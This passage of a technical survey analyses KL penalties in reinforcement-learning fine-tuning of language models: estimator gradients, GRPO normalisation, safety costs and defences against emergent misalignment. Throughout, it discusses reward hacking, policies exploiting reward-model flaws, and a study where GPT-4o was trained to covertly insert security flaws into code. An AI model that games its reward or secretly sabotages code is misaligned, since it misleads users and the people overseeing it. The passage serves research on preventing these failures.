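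If the reference model has any chance of giving a harmful answer, so does the best policy, for every positive β and every finite reward.

### Regularisers that only choose among task optima

A pull towards a reference does not always move the optimum. In *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, Friedlander and Tseng (2006) study a convex task loss f with an added convex term δφ, where φ is the regulariser and δ its weight. They call the regularisation exact if, for every δ below some positive threshold, all solutions of the combined problem also solve the original one. An exact penalty, by contrast, needs a large enough weight.

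Let θ be the probability of the good answer, so that the task loss is −θ, and replace the KL divergence with the squared distance (θ − 0.1)². The combined loss, −θ + δ(θ − 0.1)², has slope −1 + 1.8δ at θ = 1. When δ is below about 0.56, this slope is negative, so the loss is still falling when θ reaches its maximum, and the best policy always gives the good answer. When δ = 1, the best θ is 0.6.

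Whether a threshold exists depends on the selection problem of finding the task optimum with the lowest φ. Its Lagrange multiplier μ is the rate at which the lowest attainable φ falls as the task loss rises above its minimum. Friedlander and Tseng prove that the regularisation is exact if and only if this multiplier exists. If it does, the combined problem has the same solutions as the selection problem for every δ below 1/μ. In the example, μ is 1.8, which gives the threshold of 0.56.

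One direction of the proof is short. If μ is positive, a solution of the selection problem minimises φ + μf, and therefore f + φ/μ. It also minimises f, because it is a task optimum. For any δ up to 1/μ, the loss f + δφ is a weighted average of f and f + φ/μ, so the same point minimises it.

The running problem has no such multiplier when φ is the speed x. The selection problem is then to minimise x subject to (x − 2)² ≤ 0, and this constraint fails in the same way as x² ≤ 0 did earlier. Any positive weight on the speed therefore slows the machine down.

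*Exact Regularization of Linear Programs* (Friedlander, 2005) proved that every linear program has a penalty weight below which the solution stays optimal for the original problem. Markov decision processes are linear programs in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a small enough penalty on the squared distance between these frequencies and the reference policy's would only choose among task optima. Such a penalty can break ties, but it can't make an agent give up any task reward for safety.

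Computing the threshold requires solving the original problem and then the selection problem. Friedlander suggests lowering δ until the solution stops changing, at which point δ is probably small enough. The thresholds in his 26 test problems ranged from about 0.000001 to 0.99.

### Why the KL penalty is never exact here

Müller and Cayci (2024) explain in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that a KL penalty on a Markov decision process is also a regularised linear program. Yet in the two-answer example, the penalty moves the optimum at every weight, because the derivative of the divergence with respect to π(y) is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1, which goes to minus infinity as π(y) goes to zero. If the policy never gives the bad answer, moving a small amount of probability back to that answer lowers the reward slightly but lowers the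 divergence by far more per unit of probability moved.

In the example, giving up 0.01 of expected reward lowers the divergence by 7.8 times that amount. The ratio rises to 12.4 for a sacrifice of 0.0001 and to 17 for 0.000001. It has no upper limit, so the selection problem has no multiplier.

This is consistent with the result for linear programs. Both papers assume that φ is convex and finite on the whole space, including points with negative coordinates, so its slopes are finite everywhere. The KL divergence is not finite for negative probabilities, and its slope is infinite at the edge of the permitted region, where the task optimum lies.

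The error can still be tiny. By an older general bound, the reward lost is at most the weight β times the divergence of a task-optimal policy from the reference. For the two answers at β = 0.1, this bound is 0.23, but the actual loss is 0.0004. At β = 0.05, the actual loss is about 0.00000002. Müller and Cayci prove that in finite, discounted problems the loss shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/β), where Δ depends on the problem. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound.

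In the two-answer example, Δ is the difference in reward. So a β of 0.1 is very small when the rewards are 0 and 1, but not when they are 0.50 and 0.52. In the second case, the trained model's odds barely differ from the reference model's.

### Moving the optimum on purpose

The usual defence of the KL penalty is that the task reward's optimum isn't worth preserving, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from people's judgements of sampled answers, often from the reference model itself, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate, though it also limits how much the policy can learn. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024),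 in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, say that keeping it there is the penalty's main purpose. They cite experiments by Leo Gao and co-authors in which performance on the true goal began to fall once the divergence from the reference model grew too large.

On this view, the right comparison is with the best policy for the true reward, which nobody can write down. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the reference model in the same formula as a prior belief about good answers and the reward as evidence that updates it.

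The defence is correct but incomplete, because the protection can disappear abruptly as β falls. Suppose an answer exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 1 point higher than an honest answer, but the reference model is a million times less likely to give it. At β = 0.1, the reweighting multiplies its odds against the honest answer by about 22,000, which gives it 2% of the probability, while at β = 0.05 it gets 99.8%.

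The changeover happens when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference, which is about 0.072 here. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) checked this rule in a small simulation with two peaks, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1. The rule predicted a changeover at β = 0.132, and the peak with more probability under the trained policy changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

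The penalty does not protect against reward errors when the reference model gives two answers equal probability. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, points out that the proxy reward alone then determines which answer becomes more likely. If the reward model wrongly scores the worse answer 0.1 higher, a β of 0.04 makes it 12 times as likely as the better one.

### Rewards with extreme errors

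Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−st) with s > 0 as t grows. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

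The construction makes very high rewards slightly more likely. It raises the probability of a reward above a threshold t to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The table gives the resulting divergence from the reference model in a heavy-tailed case, where the reference model's probability of exceeding t is 1/t², and a light-tailed case, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
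|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, a policy that matches the reference on all but one answer in a hundred million gains 10 or more in average reward. If the high scores come from errors, its answers are no more useful than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The closed form also fails, because Z is infinite at every β.

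By contrast, they also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the true value of the best policy grow without bound. They concede that independence probably doesn't hold. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on the answers that some readers find most tedious.

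Their tests suggest that current reward models avoid this problem. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger of the two. The distributions looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case with random text. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for so much divergence. But the distribution of rewards is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

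A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the heavy-tailed case. Changing the divergence can also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare answers common. The best policy under this penalty reweights the reference by a power of the reward instead of an exponential of it, and the average reward can't grow without bound at a fixed divergence. The proof requires tails that shrink at least as fast as a stretched exponential, so it covers some heavy tails but not the 1/t² tail in the table.

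### Penalising visited states instead of actions

A policy can also go wrong without large errors in the reward, because small differences in how it acts can lead to very different places. Suppose a robot's run has 1,000 steps, and at one of them the reference turns into a side corridor with probability 0.1. A policy that always turns there, and otherwise copies the reference, has a divergence from the reference of log 10, or about 2.3, at that step and zero at the others. The average is only 0.0023 per step, but the robot may spend most of the run somewhere the reference seldom goes.

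In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and co-authors penalise a policy for visiting states more or less often than the reference policy does. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in these frequencies, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare state becomes common. They call a proxy reward usable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits, and prove that optimising such a proxy under this penalty can guarantee a gain in true reward.

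*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimises a lower bound on that gain directly. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, let r be their correlation, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward. Then

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.6 and a proxy gain of g = 0.45, the bound guarantees that a policy with a χ² of 0.25 raises the true reward by at least 0.10. If χ² is 1, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.44, even though the proxy gain is the same.

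In tests on several environments with exploitable rewards, penalising visited states always gave a higher true reward than penalising actions. The χ² penalty was usually less sensitive to its weight than the KL penalty. However, the method needs a second network to estimate the divergence, and r describes behaviour near the reference, where the proxy was least likely to be misleading. Kwa and colleagues add that KL is just as vulnerable to heavy tails when applied to visited states, so penalising states instead of actions isn't enough without also changing the divergence.

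### Lost diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if the reward is perfect. For any two answers, the closed form gives

log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, but one scores 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.001, a value described as common, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers because every answer keeps a probability above zero. The formula does keep every probability above zero, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ does little to prevent collapse in practice.

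If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β. For example, if the good answer from the first example had two correct versions, with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, they would get about 90% and 10% at β = 0.1, which is still nine to one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds when the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

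A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to output a random 1 or 2, with the same reward for either. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred.

The closed form doesn't fully explain this result. It predicts that the model keeps its original odds, so a run that settles on 2 hasn't reached the optimum, and a run that drops 2 altogether has gone past it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the result better by attributing the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, with the KL penalty only resisting it. With equal rewards and no penalty, any mixture of 1s and 2s is optimal, so training can drift by chance to all 1s or all 2s, and a small β pulls it back only weakly.

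For right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal policy is the reference model restricted to its correct answers. When the network can't represent that policy, the usual objective favours one that reliably gives a few of the correct answers over one that covers them all but makes occasional mistakes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this preference to the direction of the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the direction less important, but their argument concerns policies flexible enough to reach the optimum.

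The proposed remedy replaces the reward of every answer y above a quality threshold with the reward of a common good answer z, plus a bonus of β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), which exactly offsets the difference in probability between y and z under the reference model. The two correct versions above would then be equally likely. In the number task, many runs came close to an even split. On creative questions, a small chat model trained this way gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for the standard methods, though another measure of diversity did not improve.

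The remedy also removes some of the protection that the penalty was meant to provide. Above the threshold, rarity under the reference model no longer lowers an answer's probability. If the reward model wrongly rates a bizarre answer above the threshold, the new optimum makes that answer as likely as the good ones.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Developers often monitor the KL divergence during training and treat a small value as a sign that the model's safety has not changed much. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the average divergence over a set of prompts is at most κ, the share of unsafe answers to those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2).

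The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives in full. Let a and b be the probabilities of an unsafe answer to a given prompt under the policy and the reference. Grouping answers into safe and unsafe cannot increase the divergence, so the full divergence is at least a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). As a function of a, this expression and its slope are zero at a = b, and its second derivative, 1/(a(1 − a)), is at least 4. The divergence D is therefore at least 2(a − b)², which gives |a − b| ≤ √(D/2) for one prompt. Because the square root is concave, the same bound holds for the averages over prompts.

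A divergence of 0.02 thus allows a change of 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing a change of at most 1 point requires a divergence of no more than 0.0002. The bound is loose when unsafe answers are rare. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined inequality for small rates. With a reference rate of 0.1% and a divergence of 0.0002, the simple bound allows the rate to reach 1.1%, and the refined one only about 0.19%. Even so, a divergence of 0.08 is enough to raise the rate of a behaviour from one in a million answers to 1%.

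The guarantee covers only the prompts and context used to measure the divergence. Latif and colleagues used GRPO with a KL penalty to make a small reasoning model safer. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, and they removed it for the final test. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019, but they measured it with the system prompt in place, so it limits any change to 3 points only under that condition. A model that matched the reference perfectly with the prompt would log zero divergence, however it behaved without it.

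Latif and colleagues explain this in terms of the model's weights. For small changes to the weights, the divergence depends on how much each change alters the answers to the training prompts. Changes that affect answers only in other contexts add almost nothing to the penalty, so it doesn't restrain them.

The logged value has another limitation, which would apply even with the system prompt in place. It is an average per token, while the bound needs the divergence of whole answers, which is the sum over their tokens. Answers in this run averaged roughly 770 tokens, so the total could be nearly 1.5. That allows a change of about 85 percentage points. (The code's estimate of the divergence is also biased.)

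In the final test, 15.2% of responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4% before training, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%, mostly because the model more often failed to finish with a readable answer. That drop is only borderline significant, but the small logged divergence was no reason to rule it out.

The bound also limits how much safety can improve. A penalty strict enough to guarantee that safety gets no more than 1 point worse also guarantees that it gets no more than 1 point better, which is a drawback when the reference model is unsafe.

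A developer could instead measure the divergence on ordinary chats without the system prompt. This requires sampling answers, which a judge could then rate directly for safety. The divergence penalty would still help, because it limits change in every kind of behaviour on those prompts, including harms the judge isn't instructed to look for.

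## When the code optimises a different objective from the one written down

The closed-form optimum under a KL penalty assumes that training follows the gradient of the reward minus β times the divergence. Many language-model runs follow a different gradient because the code has to estimate the divergence from sampled answers. An estimate that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. A similar problem arises when GRPO combines a task reward with a safety cost.

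### How an accurate estimate gets the wrong slope

Suppose a policy answers "yes" with probability p, and the code records 1 for each yes and 0 for each no. The average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of p. But each recorded number is a constant, so its slope with respect to p is 0, while the slope of p is 1. Differentiating the recorded numbers misses the fact that raising p makes the code record a 1 more often.

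For any estimate K(y) that depends on the policy π, the product rule gives

∇E[K] = E[K·∇log π] + E[∇K].

The term E[K·∇log π] comes from changes in how often the policy gives each answer, and E[∇K] comes from changes in the estimate K for a fixed answer. If a developer subtracts K from the reward, the code treats K as a fixed number and computes only E[K·∇log π]. If the developer adds K to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only E[∇K].

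Three estimates of the divergence are in common use, all from a blog post by John Schulman:

- K1 = log(π/π_ref)
- K2 = ½(log(π/π_ref))²
- K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

K1 and K3 are both unbiased estimators of the KL divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples than K1, which helps explain its popularity. The published version of GRPO adds K3 to the loss.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what each estimate does there. For K1, the average gradient is

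E[∇log π] = Σ π·(∇π/π) = ∇Σπ = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. K1 in the loss therefore regularises nothing and only adds noise. For K3, the log term vanishes in the same way, and the rest averages −Σ π_ref·∇log π. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), often called forward KL, whereas the intended penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient in the loss averages exactly the gradient of reverse KL.

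The earlier example with two possible tokens shows the size of these errors. The reference gives each token a probability of 50%, and the policy gives them 90% and 10%. The table lists the average slope of each penalty as the larger probability rises from 90%. A positive slope pulls the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimate | Average value | Slope in the loss | Slope in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
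| Exact reverse KL | 0.37 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| K1 | 0.37 | 0 | 2.20 |
| K2 | 0.28 | 2.20 | −1.12 |
| K3 | 0.37 | 4.44 | −2.25 |

In this example, putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. K3 is 2.39 for the rarer token and only 0.14 for the more common one, so subtracting it from the reward makes the policy produce the rarer token even less often. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss gives a slope of 4.44 − 2.25 = 2.19, which is correct apart from rounding.

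### Where training ends up with K3 in the loss

On its own, either forward or reverse KL would lead training back to the reference model. Combined with a reward, they have different optima. For answers one token long, the best policy under forward KL is

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take the earlier two-answer case, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a reference that gives the good answer 10% of the time.

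| β | Good answers, intended penalty | Good answers, K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |

At β = 0.1, the bad answer is about 200 times as common as the written objective implies. Under the intended penalty, its probability shrinks exponentially as β falls, but with K3 in the loss, it shrinks only in proportion to β.

The swap also weakens the protection against flaws in the reward. In the earlier example, an answer scores 1 point above an honest one by exploiting such a flaw, but the reference is a million times less likely to give it. At β = 0.1, that answer gets 2% of the probability at the intended optimum and 90% at the optimum with K3 in the loss. This is because forward KL mainly penalises a policy for dropping answers that the reference gives often, and going from nearly 100% honest answers to 10% adds a penalty of only 0.23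 in reward. Training might never sample such a rare answer, so a run that stays honest doesn't show that the penalty is working.

The two gradients nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy in the two-token example gives 55% and 45%, the slopes are 0.201 for reverse KL and 0.202 for forward KL. Tang and Munos tested Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems at β = 0.001 and found that K3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards for a given divergence. They also trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the divergence between them. The models started far apart, and K3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

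### Four placements in language-model training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each model generated five answers per problem, and the code compared each answer's reward with the average of the other four, without dividing by a standard deviation. Final accuracies are averages over three seeds.

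| Placement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Full or partial collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, training should on average behave as if there were no penalty, and the stable Qwen runs did. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise destabilised the others. In the two-token example, the slope is 1.1 when the code samples the common token and −10 when it samples the rare one. These slopes cancel over many samples but may not in a small batch.

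K1 in the reward gave more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average gain was 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.9%) than on the sciences (3.7%). These are relative gains, so an increase from 50% to 53.1% would count as 6.2%.

A further experiment tested the theory more directly by putting K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. Qwen trained normally with this setup, whereas training had collapsed with K3 in the reward alone. It also did better than with K3 in the loss alone and, on the science tests, better than with K1 in the reward.

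The accuracy gains are weaker evidence that the correct gradient is better in itself. Penalties with the same β can differ in strength. In the two-token example, K3 in the loss gives a penalty gradient twice as large as the exact one. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy throughout, so K1 may have done better partly because its penalty was weaker. When Tang and Munos compared runs at equal divergence instead of equal β, they found little difference. Accuracy also differs from the penalised objective, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the model trained without any KL penalty did best.

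Large training systems often train the policy on answers written by a slightly older version of it, which makes all four placements biased. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised such training in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

### Tokens and whole answers

Even K2 can miss part of the gradient if the code applies it to each token separately. Suppose the policy and the reference are both equally likely to begin an answer with "Sure" or "Sorry". Their continuations are identical after "Sorry" but have a divergence of 2 after "Sure". If p is the policy's probability of "Sure", the total divergence is 2p plus the divergence on the first token. The first-token divergence has zero slope at p = 0.5, where the two models agree, so the correct gradient comes from the 2p term and lowers p. With separate penalties, the first token gets no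 gradient from its own penalty, and the other penalties affect only the later tokens.

Applying K2 to the log-ratio of the whole answer includes this effect. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in no fixed order and so have no convenient token-by-token probabilities. When they trained a model on Sudoku, K2 in the loss was stable and reached the highest reward. With K1, the reward collapsed to zero partway through, and with K3 it stayed low. K3 contains the ratio π_ref/π, which becomes enormous for whole answers. For example, a difference of 10 in log-probability makes it about 22,000.

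*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, states that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the K3 term wrong. It recommends putting K1 in the reward, and that developers record which estimate they used and where they placed it. Putting K1 in the reward suits the method that Shah and colleagues used, but GRPO changes the reward before using it to update the model.

### What GRPO's division does to the objective

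GRPO's subtraction of the group mean is harmless on average, but its division by the group's standard deviation gives different prompts different weights. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so in a large group the average update is

∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p),

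as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, set out. Training therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average of p. An improvement of one percentage point counts about five times as much at p = 0.99 or 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

The two objectives have the same optimum if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly, but their optima may differ if it can't. Suppose one way of reasoning solves 99% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, while another solves 90% and 55%. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the second solves more overall, 72.5% against 69.5%. But the two values of 2 arcsin √p add up to 4.31 for the first and 4.17 for the second, so GRPO favours the first.

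When the KL penalty is part of the reward, GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation along with the rest of the reward. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards are 1 − βDᵢ, where β is the penalty's weight and Dᵢ is the log-ratio of answer i. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (D̄ − Dᵢ)/std(D), where D̄ is the average log-ratio. β cancels, so lowering it a hundredfold doesn't weaken the penalty in these groups.

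When Yao and colleagues put K1 in the reward under GRPO, training collapsed for all three Qwen3 models they tried (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters). They had predicted that misweighting the penalty this way would cause trouble, though the runs don't isolate it as the cause. Their remedy is to compute the advantage from correctness alone and then subtract, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. This keeps the penalty at its stated weight and includes the effect of early tokens on later ones.

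The remedy helped most with the largest model. With it, the model solved 96.1% of problems on a 500-problem MATH test at least once in 16 tries, compared with 90.2% with the usual penalty in the loss and 91.6% with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 91.1% to 92.9% on MATH but fell from 46.5% to 41.1% on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

### Adding a safety cost

The same division affects a safety cost that a developer subtracts from the reward. Suppose four answers to a prompt have task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and safety costs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so one of the two correct answers is unsafe. With a weight of 1 on the cost, the combined scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, which gives advantages of −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. The unsafe correct answer ties with the wrong answers, as the weight implies. Within this group,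 the division multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, so it does not change the balance between reward and cost.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse what happens when the weight is a Lagrange multiplier λ that changes during training. Let N_R and N_C be the updates that the reward and the cost would each produce without division, and let σ be the standard deviation of the combined score S. The update is

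g = (N_R − λN_C)/σ.

In simplified form, their theorem says that g responds to λ at the rate

∂g/∂λ = −N_C/σ + g·Cov(S, C)/σ²,

where C is the cost. The extra term with the covariance appears because changing λ also changes σ. Girgis and colleagues argue that it alters the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints. Within one group it can't, because the term is a multiple of g and so only changes the length of the step.

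The balance between correctness and safety shifts from prompt to prompt. Suppose a developer sets the weight on the cost to 0.01, so that one violation should matter a hundredth as much as one correct answer. On a prompt where two of the four answers are correct and none is unsafe, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and dividing by their standard deviation of 0.5 raises the weight on correctness from 1 to 2. On another prompt, where all four answers are correct and one is unsafe, the scores are 0.99, 1, 1 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.00433, so the division raises the weight on the violation from 0.01 to 2.31. Over these two prompts, a violation matters slightly more than a correct answer.

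This may explain a result from Girgis and colleagues' small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava on a fifth of the squares and keep its battery charged. With fixed weights, the agent avoided lava almost completely even when lava had the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01. The agent earned task reward only by reaching the goal, so in groups where every run failed, the lava cost could dominate the advantages however small its weight.

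### Standardising reward and cost separately

Girgis and colleagues' remedy is to standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them with the multipliers. A small weight then has a small effect even when the answers in the group are otherwise equal. In the example where one of four correct answers is unsafe, a weight of 0.01 gives the unsafe answer an advantage of −0.017 instead of −1.73.

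But normalising rewards and costs separately also changes the balance between them within a group. For four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and costs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the standard deviations are 0.5 for the rewards and 0.433 for the costs. With equal weights, the advantages become −0.73, 1.58, −0.42 and −0.42. The first answer, which is correct but unsafe, now ranks below the two wrong answers, even though reward minus cost is 0 for all three.

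The shift is larger for rare violations. If one answer in a group of 100 breaks a rule, the standard deviation of the cost is 0.0995, so dividing by it multiplies the weight of that violation by about ten. If half the answers are correct, the division only doubles the weight on correctness. So a violation that the developer meant to offset one correct answer now offsets about five. If half the answers break the rule, each violation still offsets only one.

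Groups in practice are usually smaller. In a group of 16, the largest factor for a single violation is about 4.1. If 1% of answers contain violations, 85% of groups have none and so produce no safety signal. Extra pressure against rare violations may be welcome in a safety term, but the developer didn't choose its strength, which changes with the group size and the violation rate.

An adjustable multiplier can compensate for part of this, because it keeps rising while the model exceeds the limit. But training then stops where the divided gradients balance, whereas the KKT conditions require the undivided gradients to balance. The resulting model may meet the limit exactly and still perform worse on the task than the best model that meets it. Girgis and colleagues say that their method does not imply "exact preservation of the original unnormalized Lagrangian objective", and claim only that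 it makes learning more stable.

### Results in driving and mathematics

The grid-world results support the claim about stability. With limits of 1% on both lava and low battery, combining the reward and costs before standardising drove both violation rates almost to zero early in training, even though the learned multipliers were small. When the reward and costs were standardised separately, the rates rose towards the limits, and learning varied less across five seeds.

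Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes in the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. The main reward covered progress and comfort, and the constraints required 99% of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with a serious violation. Each table cell gives the result on real scenes, then on harder synthetic ones.

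| Method | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789, 0.756 | 0.836, 0.878 | 0.651, 0.444 |
| Combined, then standardised | 0.887, 0.784 | 0.868, 0.939 | 0.743, 0.436 |
| Standardised separately | 0.928, 0.830 | 0.796, 0.863 | 0.774, 0.516 |
| PPO with Lagrangian weights | 0.891, 0.812 | 0.721, 0.767 | 0.737, 0.536 |

Standardising the signals separately gave safer driving with less progress, but it did not reach 99% on the drivable area either. When the code combined the signals first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero, yet progress kept improving for much of the run. This is expected from the cancellation, because in any group where all the plans obey the rules equally, progress provides the whole advantage, however small its weight.

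The mathematics test ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The main objective was to give short answers, subject to limits on formatting and a minimum rate of correct answers of 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest. The table gives correctness on test problems and average length in tokens.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
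| Combined, then standardised | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Standardised separately | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |
| PPO with Lagrangian weights | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |

Separate standardisation was more accurate at every model size. The difference was clearest for the 7B model, where the alternative cut answers to less than half the length and lost 15.6 points of correctness. All the test results fell short of the required rates. Another method, GDPO, also standardises each signal separately but uses fixed weights, and its 7B model was correct only 76.8% of the time. Separate standardisation alone was therefore not enough to protect correctness. The driving and mathematics figures have no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

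*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same remedy to robot arms that learn inside a video model of their surroundings. On the benchmark's easier level, its policies completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than those of the best competing method. The competing methods differ in many other ways, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of standardising separately.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the group mean without the division, as Shah and colleagues did in their main experiments. Reward and cost then keep the developer's weights on every prompt. Girgis and colleagues didn't include GRPO without the division in their comparisons, so their results can't show whether separate standardisation has any benefit beyond avoiding the damage caused by dividing the combined score.

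## What fine-tuning experiments show

Companies that sell access to a language model often let customers fine-tune it on their own examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a written answer, and the model learns to make each token of the answer more likely. The training code has the full token probabilities of both the original model and the one being fine-tuned at every position, so it can compute a KL penalty exactly, without the sampled estimates that cause trouble in reinforcement learning.

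Providers have a particular reason to want a safety term in fine-tuning, because training a model on a narrow bad habit can make its behaviour broadly harmful. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, and the model then also behaved badly on prompts unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in reinforcement learning on reasoning models and in models that never had safety training.

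### Seven ways to contain the damage

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a provider could apply without inspecting the customer's data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. The defences work in quite different ways:

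- The KL penalty adds λ times the divergence from the original model, measured on the customer's own examples.
- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
- SafeLoRA edits the weight changes after training, projecting some of them onto a direction associated with alignment.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model has less need to learn the trait itself.
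- Inoculation prompting has a similar aim, but simply tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
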